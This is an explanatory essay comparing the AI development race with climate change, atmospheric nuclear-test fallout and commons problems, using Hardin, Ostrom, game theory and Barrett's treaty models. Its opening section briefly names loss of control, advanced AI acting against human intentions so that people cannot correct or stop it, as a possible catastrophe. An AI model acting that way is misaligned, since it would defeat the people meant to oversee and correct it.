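# The AI race compared with climate change, nuclear fallout and antibiotic overuse

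## Private gain and shared harm

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model for dangerous behavior gives its rivals three months to advance. As of late 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest models. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are trying to catch up, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The United States and China also compete as states.

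Whoever wins the AI race could keep a large part of the profit and power, while a catastrophe would reach far beyond the company that caused it. One such catastrophe is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it. Greenhouse gas emissions and antibiotic overuse also combine private gain with shared harm, as atmospheric nuclear tests did. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, draws on similar precedents from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The best-known account of the pattern describes herders grazing cattle on shared pasture.

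### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all. Each herdsman considers whether to add one more animal. He would keep everything the animal sells for, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal would also eat grass that the other cattle need, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and he and the others keep adding more for the same reason until the pasture fails. The arrangement can last for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small, but it breaks down once the herds can grow.

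Pollution is the same problem in reverse, because people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin's examples include radioactive waste in water and dangerous fumes in the air. A factory owner dumps waste because cleaning it would cost him more than his own share of the damage. The air can't be fenced like a pasture, so Hardin concluded that pollution calls for laws or taxes that make cleaning up cheaper than dumping.

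Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience, which put people who heed them at a disadvantage against those who do not. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", with everyday examples such as taxes and parking meters. His real target was population growth, and he wanted to end the freedom to have as many children as one likes. His argument about the pasture does not depend on that aim, however, and *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) recounts how economists took up his phrase and largely forgot his concern with population.

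### The private-share rule

An external cost is the part of an action's harm that falls on people other than the one who acts. Suppose that an action brings the actor a gain *g* and causes total harm *h*, and that the actor bears a share *s* of the harm. An actor who looks only to its own interest will act whenever

*g* > *s* × *h*

The external cost is the rest of the harm, (1 − *s*) × *h*, which plays no part in the decision. Hardin makes the same comparison in his Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*, where the herdsman's private gain exceeds his share of the "commonized" loss.

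If *g* = 10, *h* = 100 and *s* = 5%, the actor gains 10, bears 5 of the harm and comes out 5 ahead. The world as a whole gains 10 and loses 100, a net loss of 90. With the same *g* and *h*, the actor would hold back only if its share of the harm rose above 10%.

Private and common interest conflict only when the gain, *g*, lies between the actor's share of the harm, *s* × *h*, and the total harm, *h*. Below that range, self-interest is enough to stop the actor. Above it, the act is worth doing on balance, though the victims may deserve compensation. Hardin's figures are at the upper edge of the range, since a gain of nearly 1 against a loss of 1 leaves the village about where it was. His pasture heads for ruin because, once the land holds more animals than it can support, each additional animal does more damage than the last.

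Now suppose there are twenty such actors, each bearing 5% of all the harm. If all of them act, each gains 10 and bears 5% of 2,000, which is 100, so each ends up 90 worse off than if nobody had acted. If one of them holds back while the others act, it gives up its gain of 10 and still bears 5% of the 1,900 that the others cause, which is 95. That leaves it 5 worse off than if it had acted too. This is a commons problem, because each actor gains by adding to the shared harm even though all twenty would be better off under a pact in which everyone held back.

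The sum assumes that each act adds the same amount of harm. Where that is not true, *h* has to stand for the harm that one actor's choice adds, given what the others do, which can be much more or much less than an equal share of the total.

### Public goods and free riding

If nineteen of twenty actors show restraint, the twentieth benefits whether or not it joins them. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside, 2009) explains that one person's use of a public good leaves just as much for others, and that typically nobody can be excluded from it. A lighthouse is the classic example, because its beam serves every ship that passes. A stable climate is also a public good. Grass on an open pasture is not quite one, because the grass one cow eats is no longer available to the next, even though outsiders are hard to keep away.

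Free riding means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without restraining oneself. The physicist David MacKay, in *numbers, not adjectives*, illustrated the temptation with a game. Ten players have €100 each and may put any part of it into a pot. The pot doubles, and all ten share it equally regardless of what they put in. If everyone puts in everything, each leaves with €200. But a player gets back only 20 cents of every euro he puts in. A player who keeps his money while the other nine put in all of theirs leaves with €280, and one who puts in everything while the others keep theirs leaves with €20. If all ten keep their money for this reason, each leaves with €100. Blomquist and colleagues expect developers to underinvest in AI safety for the same reason.

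### Commons that last

Real herdsmen talk to each other, unlike Hardin's. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which the users of a shared resource had made their own rules and maintained them. The youngest of these arrangements was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

One example is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people with a shared summer pasture in the mountains. In 1483 the villagers formed an association to regulate it. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send up more cows than he could feed through the winter. Outsiders who bought land in the village did not acquire grazing rights. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. Cheating was also hard to hide, because each family's share of the cheese depended on how many cows it sent, so somebody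 had to count them at once. The land has stayed productive for centuries.

Ostrom found no single set of rules that worked everywhere, but the lasting arrangements had features in common. They clearly limited who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions and could be changed by the users. The users, or people answerable to them, monitored its use. Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders, users could settle disputes cheaply, and the government let them run their own affairs. The low fines surprised Ostrom, since rule-breakers could often have gained far more than they risked.

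Frischmann and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, people who decide alone and anonymously overuse a shared resource, much as Hardin predicted. When they can talk face to face between rounds, they come close to the best joint result, although standard game theory predicts that talking will change nothing. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded part of the point, writing that his weightiest mistake, to judge from his critics, was to leave out the word "unmanaged".

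How far does this reach beyond the village? Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, list five conditions that make a commons easier to govern:

- People can monitor the resource and its use cheaply. Trees are easier than fish.
- The resource, the technology and the number of users change at a moderate pace.
- The users meet often and know each other well enough to build trust.
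- They can keep outsiders away at low cost.
- They support monitoring and enforcement.

Few places meet all five, and a problem that involves every country will usually fail several. Robert Netting, the anthropologist who did the fieldwork in Törbel, complained in *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity* (1993) that Hardin had the history wrong, since Europe's community pastures were never open to everyone. But he accepted that the heedless herdsman might be a fair picture of industrial air pollution. Hardin's story may therefore fit global pollution better than it fits pastures.

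Size alone does not determine whether a shared resource can be governed, however. Dietz and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, as a success on a global scale. *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* tested Ostrom's principles on five large cases, including the ozone layer and the Atlantic bluefin tuna. Clear boundaries, monitoring and sanctions explained success well, but some of the other principles did not.

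### Two games

We can use game theory to specify more exactly what kind of help a group needs. Suppose countries A and B can each take an action that gains the actor 10 and causes 16 of harm, split equally between them. Under the private-share rule, each should act, since its gain of 10 exceeds its 8 share of the harm. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
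| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| **A acts** | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. If B holds back, A gets 2 by acting and 0 by holding back. If B acts, A gets −6 by acting and −8 by holding back. Acting is better by 2 either way, so even a promise from B that A fully believes gives A no reason to hold back. A fine above 2 on each act would make restraint the better choice for both countries.

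Countries have no world government above them to collect a fine. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) wrote that the lack of a central authority is fatal to the common good in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Cooperation is more likely when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each side can then respond to a defection by defecting later.

Now suppose, with everything else unchanged, that a country that holds back will cut its trade with a country that acts. The country that acts loses 5 as a result and, for simplicity, the country that cuts trade loses nothing.

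| | B holds back | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −8, −3 |
| **A acts** | −3, −8 | −6, −6 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to defect if the other defects. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait too.

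In the second table, both countries can end up at 0 or at −6, and neither will leave either position on its own. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Holding back is the better bet for A once it thinks the chance that B will do the same is slightly more than 40%. A stag hunt therefore calls for mutual assurance, through inspections, public commitments or anything else that makes the other side's restraint believable. Punishment isn't needed, because each country already prefers to hold back if the other does.

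In disease eradication, a country's incentive to act can depend on what other countries do. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes a case in which eliminating a disease is not worthwhile for any country while others still harbor it, but becomes worthwhile for each country once all the others have eliminated it. The review also describes a case in which the last country still gains nothing by eliminating the disease, so the others have to pay or press it to do so.

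The two tables differ only in what happens to a country that acts while the other holds back, and a treaty can change that outcome. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that stayed out faced the threat of trade sanctions once enough others had joined. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, credits those sanctions with solving both the free-rider problem and the assurance problem. Anomaly adds that cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals made an agreement far easier to reach than one on fossil fuels.

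### Barrett's kinds of global public good

Two-player games leave out a question that matters a great deal with nearly 200 countries: how many of them have to cooperate? In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods largely by the answer. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reprinted his classification, which also has a fifth kind, for common technical standards. The other four are these:

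| Kind | Supply depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating smallpox | Yes, unless countries need only coordinate |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |

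One country with the means and the motive could provide an asteroid defense. A large country might well pay for it alone, since the damage it would itself avoid exceeds the cost. Even so, Anomaly notes, leaders would rather another capable country paid, so the world may get less of such goods than it should.

A country that did nothing about smallpox could undo its neighbors' work. Health officials feared "ping-pong smallpox", in which infection passed back and forth across borders. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* recounts that a 1960 conference urged countries to synchronize their campaigns, but that Brazil and many African states declined to start one. Dedicated international funding from 1967 onward helped more countries join.

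Mutual restraint needs no such funds, because there is no shared project to pay for. It does need each party to be confident that the others are holding back too, and a penalty for those that don't. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and AI Impacts, following Barrett, attributes much of this to a taboo, because a country that broke it would badly damage its reputation and might set off a nuclear war.

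When the result depends on countries' aggregate effort, a small country that defects does less harm. Monaco could ignore climate change altogether without measurably changing the temperature. But the same is true of many other countries taken one at a time, and each can work out that its own cuts would cost it more than they would save it.

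## Greenhouse gas emissions

Whether a country gains by cutting its emissions depends on how much warming each ton of carbon dioxide causes and how much of the damage falls within its own borders. Scientists know the warming per ton fairly well, but economists have only rough estimates of where the damage falls.

A coal-fired power station emits roughly one ton of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity, about what an American home uses in a month. If clean power would have cost the company that runs the station $30 more to supply, that $30 is its gain from emitting the ton, the *g* of the private-share rule. The carbon dioxide spreads through the atmosphere and warms the whole planet for centuries. The company's owners suffer some of that harm, but they are a few thousand people among eight billion, so their share, *s*, is close to zero. The company therefore burns the coal.

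A government can correct this at home by taxing carbon or capping emissions. But if it cares only about its own citizens, it will set the tax to match the harm they suffer and ignore the harm to people abroad.

### Why each ton adds about the same warming

Warming has so far risen almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that five years of emissions at the current rate add about 200 billion tons and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That comes to half a trillionth of a degree per ton.

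The line is straight because two effects roughly cancel. The heat that carbon dioxide traps depends on the logarithm of its concentration, so each additional ton traps slightly less than the one before. Going from 280 parts per million to 560 traps as much extra heat as going from 560 to 1,120. However, the oceans and the land, which absorb about half of what people emit, take up a smaller fraction as emissions mount, so more of each additional ton stays in the air.

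The timing of emissions has little effect on warming. If all emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which would tend to cool the surface. But as the deep ocean warmed, it would draw less heat from the surface, which would tend to warm it. These effects roughly cancel, so the surface temperature would stay about level for decades. The location of emissions matters even less, because winds mix carbon dioxide around the world within a year or two.

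According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), people will emit about 43.3 billion tons of carbon dioxide this year. At UNEP's rate, that will warm the planet by roughly 0.02°C. China, the largest emitter, produces 32% of the emissions from fossil fuels, which adds about 0.006°C a year. If China stopped emitting completely for a year, no one would notice a difference in the weather.

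Carbon dioxide is a clear case of accumulating harm, in which each act adds a little to the damage. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so its warming depends more on the current rate of emission than on the total emitted. A third degree of warming will probably do more damage than the first did, and UNEP warns that each fraction of a degree raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, ocean currents and coral reefs. Some of these systems may have tipping points, which researchers have simulated in laboratory games. Nobody knows exactly where the tipping points are, so each ton emitted adds a little to the risk of crossing one.

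### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is economists' estimate, in money, of the harm from emitting one ton of carbon dioxide. In the lecture *Country-level social cost of carbon*, Ricke (2021) defines it as the present value of the additional damage from a small extra release of carbon dioxide, compared with a future in which emissions continue as usual.

"Present value" means later damage counts for less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today. At 1% it counts as $37, and at 5% as less than $1. Much of the disagreement over the social cost of carbon comes from the choice of discount rate.

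The lecture shares its title with a 2018 article by Ricke, Drouet and colleagues, *Country-level social cost of carbon*, which estimated the harm country by country. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, describes the four steps of the calculation:

1. Project each country's population and economy.
2. Work out how much an extra ton of carbon dioxide changes the temperature there.
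3. Estimate what that change does to the country's economy.
4. Discount the future losses to a present value.

The harm to the world is the sum of the harms to each country. Ricke and colleagues' median estimate of this total was $417 a ton, with a 66% confidence interval from $177 to $805. India, China, Saudi Arabia and the United States consistently bore large shares of it. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage* puts the harm to the United States at nearly $48 a ton. The table compares this figure with Ricke and colleagues' median estimates for India and China.

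| | Harm from one ton | Share of the world's harm |
|---|---|---|
| World | $417 | 100% |
| India | $86 | about 21% |
| United States | $48 | about 12% |
| China | $24 | about 6% |

These shares are approximate because each is one median divided by another. A country and the world would judge the same investment differently. If the United States counted only its own climate damage, it would gain by replacing coal at $30 a ton but not at $100, even though the world as a whole would save $417 a ton. On the same basis, China would reject even the $30 investment. A small country that bears a thousandth of the harm would pay no more than 42 cents a ton.

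*Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon* (2024) gives a range of estimates from another model. Under one scenario of future emissions and four sets of assumptions about damage, the United States bears between 5% and 10% of the harm, the European Union between 5% and 11%, and Japan and Russia 1% or 2% each. The estimated harm to the whole world ranges from about $120 to about $960 a ton. Changing the assumptions therefore multiplies the harm by eight but only doubles the American share, so economists know a country's share of the harm (*s*) better than the harm itself (*h*). Across both sets of estimates, a large emitter such as the United States, China or India bears about 5% to 20% of the harm from its own emissions.

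The dollar figures deserve more caution. Ricke's team based its damage estimates on how economies responded to past swings in temperature, and some economists think this method overstates the long-run harm. The method also implies that a few cold countries would gain from a little more warming, which is why the scale on Ricke's map starts at −$20 a ton. Those countries would have no selfish reason to cut emissions.

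American policy has changed depending on whose harm the government counts. The Obama administration counted harm to the whole world. The first Trump administration counted only harm within the United States and chose a higher discount rate, which lowered its estimates to around $3 a ton. According to Inside Climate News, Ricke replied that her estimate for the United States alone was close to the Obama administration's figure for the whole world. If she is right, the United States could justify much stricter limits on emissions without counting harm to other countries.

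Countries do not cut emissions even as far as their own interest suggests. According to a university press release by Clark on the 2018 study, the researchers think many governments have not yet recognized their own risk. The release also calls it paradoxical that the European Union has led on climate although the United States and India face greater harm. The paradox looks weaker on the 2024 estimates, in which Europe's share of the harm is about as large as America's. But national shares of the harm clearly do not explain everything governments do. Cuts also cost money before the next election, while most of the savings go to people who are not yet old enough to vote.

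The economist Tol, who has made his own national estimates of the social cost of carbon, thinks the pledges under the Paris Agreement look like a game in which each country ignores the harm it does to others. *National social cost of carbon* (2025) argues that national figures matter most when countries do not cooperate in this way. A treaty is supposed to make countries count the harm they do abroad as well.

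### Barrett's result on treaties

No world government exists to enforce environmental treaties, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined two models of such treaties and found that when many countries share a resource, the treaties can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

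Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs that country *q*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because a second would cost it more than the 1 it gets back. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so in a treaty of *k* countries, each cuts *k* units.

In a treaty with four members, each country cuts emissions by 4 units at a cost of 8. If one leaves, it cuts only 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, saving 7.5. The remaining three then cut only 3 units each, so the four countries' total cut falls from 16 units to 10. The country that left loses 6 in benefits from the smaller total cut, but it still comes out 1.5 ahead, so it leaves.

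With three members, each cuts 3 units at a cost of 4.5. A country that leaves saves 4. The other two then cut 2 units each, and the total for the three countries falls from 9 to 5, so the leaver also loses 4 and has nothing to gain by going. In general, a member stays only if

2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

where the left side is the benefit it would lose by leaving and the right side is the cost it would save. For any treaty of two or more, this holds only up to *k* = 3, whether the world has ten countries or two hundred.

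In a model with 100 countries, each country gets a payoff of 5,000 if all of them cooperate to cut emissions and 99.5 if there is no treaty. A treaty among three countries raises payoffs only slightly, and it helps outsiders more than members, with outsiders getting 105.5 and members 101.5.

The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Other assumptions allow larger treaties, but Barrett found that a treaty with many members tends to be possible only when cooperation adds little. Paying reluctant countries, or linking climate to another issue such as trade, can also keep a larger treaty stable.

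In Barrett's second model, the countries interact repeatedly. The others can punish a defector by emitting more, but this also hurts them, so they would rather forgive the defector and start afresh. A defector that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. Barrett therefore allowed only punishments that the other countries would want to carry out. When the group is large, such punishments are too weak to support deep cuts in emissions.

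### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialized countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. It set no limits for developing countries, including China. The United States signed it but never ratified it. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus a 30% penalty, in the next period, but it could avoid this by not accepting a target for that period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

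Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, thought Kyoto's limits were too generous but argued that tightening them would not be enough. A new arrangement would also have to make countries join and comply. A trade restriction might do both, though he doubted that other countries would see a severe one as credible or legitimate. He preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. In 2016, governments did something like this for hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, by adding them to the Montreal Protocol.

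The Paris Agreement of 2015 took nearly the opposite approach to Kyoto's. Each country writes its own pledge, reports on its progress and is supposed to submit a stronger pledge every five years. A country that misses its target faces no penalty. Almost every country joined, as Barrett's analysis would predict for a treaty that requires so little of its members. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP nevertheless credits Paris with a key role in lowering projections of warming and encouraging renewable energy. Solar panel prices were already falling before 2015, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the treaty.

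### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is a penalty for staying out, so it need not depend on the carbon emitted in making each product. If the penalty is large enough, it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, as the loss of trade did in the second table of the previous section.

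In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, a tariff of a few percent was enough to get nearly every region to participate when the carbon price was $25 a ton. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation.

The cost of belonging to a carbon-pricing club rises much faster than the carbon price. A country that emits 500 million tons a year and cuts 10% of that for every $25 on the price would cut 50 million tons at $25. The cheapest of these cuts cost almost nothing and the most expensive cost $25, so the average is $12.50 and the bill is about $0.6 billion a year. At $100, the country would cut 200 million tons at an average of $50, for a bill of $10 billion. The price is four times as high and the bill sixteen times as high, but the tariff on outsiders is the same. If the tariff cost the country $2 billion a year, the country would join a club with a $25 price but not one with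 a $100 price.

Barrett's worry about credibility applies here too. A tariff also hurts consumers in the country that imposes it, and the outsiders may retaliate. Nordhaus acknowledged that international trade law would have to change to allow his club.

The closest existing policy to Nordhaus's tariff is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers of steel, cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. It is narrower than the tariff because it protects European producers from rivals who pay nothing for carbon but does not penalize a country for its emissions as a whole. Even so, many developing countries object to it as a unilateral trade measure. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, describes the charge as one of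 the grievances at the UN climate talks in November 2026.

### Emissions and pledges in late 2026

Those talks, held in Antalya, Turkey, ended without an overall agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries complained about the lack of money. Outside the formal negotiations, about 80 countries backed a goal of getting 35% of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035.

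The United States left the Paris Agreement on January 27, 2026, and is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention on February 27, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would have to rejoin the convention as well.

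Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, reports that the Trump administration withdrew support for wind and solar power, ended limits on greenhouse gases from fossil-fuel power plants, and scrapped the scientific finding behind federal climate rules. UNEP expects recent American policy changes to add 0.9 billion tons of emissions by 2030, about as much as Japan emits in a year. American emissions should still fall, but more slowly than they would have without these changes.

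The Global Carbon Project expects global emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tons, partly because the conflict in Iran raised oil prices. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use more than offset the decline, so it expects total carbon dioxide emissions to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tons. Over the past decade, according to the UNEP summary on Desdemona Despair, 63 countries cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tons a year, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

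The same summary compares the latest pledges with what two temperature goals would require. All the figures are cuts from the 2025 level.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries keep them | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Staying below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Peaking at 1.7–1.8°C and returning to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialization. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports UNEP's projection that warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and 2.8°C on current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3–2.5°C with pledges kept. The loss of the American pledge accounts for about half of the increase in the projection with pledges.

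### Why emissions have not grown faster

These results are poor, but better than one would expect from Barrett's model alone. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by only 0.3% a year in the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

The most important reason is that clean energy became cheap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, found that the unit cost of solar power fell by 85% and that of wind power by 55% between 2010 and 2019. In the private-share rule, this reduces *g*, the gain from burning fuel. Where a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, *g* is negative and even a selfish country will build the solar farm. Additional solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project, and China accounts for half of the emissions avoided through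 renewable energy and electric vehicles. Countries that subsidized solar panels when they were expensive helped all other countries, because the resulting price cuts were available to everyone.

Burning coal also causes harm that does not cross many borders. Its smoke damages lungs in nearby cities, and it does so now. Calling this local harm *l*, a country has reason to burn the coal only if

*g* > *s* × *h* + *l*

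Suppose coal saves a country $100 for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits. The country will burn the coal if its share of the climate damage is $48 a ton, but not if the smoke does another $60 a ton of damage to its own people. The smoke damage leads to lower carbon dioxide emissions only if the country responds by burning less coal, because filters that catch soot and sulfur let the carbon dioxide through.

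It also helps that countries are not competing for a single prize. A country that gives up coal can still benefit from other sources of energy, whatever its neighbors burn. Trade is the main exception. A steelmaker that pays for its emissions may lose business to a foreign rival that does not, a problem Europe designed its border charge to address. Countries that export oil also lose income when their customers switch to electric cars.

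Warming is slow enough for countries to change course. They can see what a policy did, copy what worked elsewhere and revise their pledges every five years. Between its 2024 and 2025 reports, UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C to 2.8°C, though part of the change came from new methods. Changing policy can limit future warming, but it doesn't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C would require removing roughly 320 billion tons over the century. Each year, methods other than tree planting and similar conventional measures currently remove less carbon dioxide than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

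## Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons in the open air between 1945 and 1980. Like carbon dioxide, the fallout crossed borders and harmed people who gained nothing from the tests. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had produced most of the fallout, agreed to stop testing in the air, and none has conducted an atmospheric test since.

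In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation, counted 543 atmospheric tests with a total yield of 440 megatons. That is the explosive energy of 440 million tons of TNT, or about 29,000 Hiroshima bombs. The 25 largest tests accounted for nearly two thirds of the total yield.

### How fallout reached distant people

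When a bomb splits uranium or plutonium atoms, the fragments include radioactive strontium-90 and iodine-131. The explosion also releases neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14.

A bomb that exploded on the ground dropped about half of its strontium within a few thousand kilometers, while one that exploded high in the air left almost nothing nearby. Large explosions carried debris into the stratosphere, above the rain, and it took more than a year on average to come down. Most of it fell in the hemisphere where the test took place, so from 1953 to 1965 about five times as much strontium-90 fell in the north as in the south.

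Strontium-90 loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. Rain washed it onto crops and pasture, and people consumed it in bread, vegetables and milk. It is chemically similar to calcium, so their bodies built some of it into bones and teeth.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so most of what entered the stratosphere decayed there. The iodine that reached people came mainly from debris lower in the atmosphere, which winds can carry across a continent in days. Cows ate contaminated grass, children drank the milk, and the iodine collected in the children's thyroid glands. Researchers estimated thyroid doses for 3,545 people who had lived near the Nevada test site, and the five with the highest doses had all drunk milk from a family goat.

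Carbon-14 has a half-life of about 5,700 years. It combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which plants absorb, so it ends up in everyone's food. The tests added only about 2% to the world's natural stock, but people will be eating the extra carbon-14 for thousands of years.

The sievert is a unit for the harm that radiation can do to a person. Natural sources give the average person about 2.4 thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts, a year. UNSCEAR estimates that the average yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about 5% of the natural dose, and fell below 0.006 in the 1990s. The yearly averages from fallout add up to 3.5 millisieverts over all future generations.

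### Castle Bravo

People close to the tests sometimes received far larger doses. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

The wind carried radioactive coral dust east. Within hours it was falling on 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae atolls, 200 kilometers away, and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. It also reached 28 American servicemen on Rongerik and 159 people on Utrik. The Americans evacuated the atolls within a few days, but by then the people on Rongelap had received an average of 1.9 sieverts from radiation outside the body, about 17,000 times the world's average dose from fallout in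 1963. The fishermen received between 1.7 and 6 sieverts, doses that can be fatal, and the boat's radio operator died that September.

Castle Bravo was one of 67 American tests in the Marshall Islands. Makhijani calculates in *Legacy of US nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands* (2025) that their combined yield was equivalent to exploding one Hiroshima bomb every day for 20 years. In 1946, after the United States had decided to test at Bikini, an American commodore asked the people there to leave their homes "for the welfare of all men".

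### The baby tooth survey

The *Lucky Dragon* incident made fallout a political issue around the world. Americans soon learned that fallout was also in their own children's bodies. At the end of the 1950s, scientists and residents in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth and measuring the strontium-90 in them. Schools, churches and scout groups helped, and children who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". By 1970 the survey had collected about 320,000 teeth, according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022).

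The best-known result, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is that children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950. The ratio is so high partly because large-scale testing had hardly begun in 1950. It is not direct evidence about illness, since the survey did not follow the children's health, according to UNC's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

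According to History News Network, the organizers sent information to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Many accounts credit the survey with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty. The fiftyfold increase cannot have contributed, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. Kennedy could have seen only the lower but rising levels in children born in the 1950s. Fallout clearly mattered to him, or at least to his case for the treaty, since he warned Americans of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", words that CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) connects with a briefing on the survey.

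### How many people the tests will kill

Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made one of the first estimates. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, assumed that the harm is proportional to the dose, however small, and that 30 billion people would be alive over the next few thousand years. For the carbon-14 from one megaton, he multiplied three numbers:

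0.00075 roentgens each × 30 billion people × 0.0003 victims per roentgen ≈ 6,700 victims

A roentgen is roughly a hundredth of a sievert. With rounding, Sakharov got 6,600 victims per megaton. Strontium and cesium brought the total to about 10,000 per megaton, or 500,000 for the 50 megatons he thought countries had exploded by then. He counted hereditary disease, cancer and shortened lives together. He was most troubled that nobody could ever prove that radiation had caused a particular death, and that future generations could not defend themselves.

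The American chemist Linus Pauling (1959) attributed about 10% of hereditary defects to natural radiation, and about 1% of that radiation to carbon-14, so natural carbon-14 would cause about 0.1% of hereditary defects. He reasoned that extra carbon-14 would add defects in proportion. In 1958 he had estimated that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects, along with several hundred thousand stillbirths and deaths before or soon after birth.

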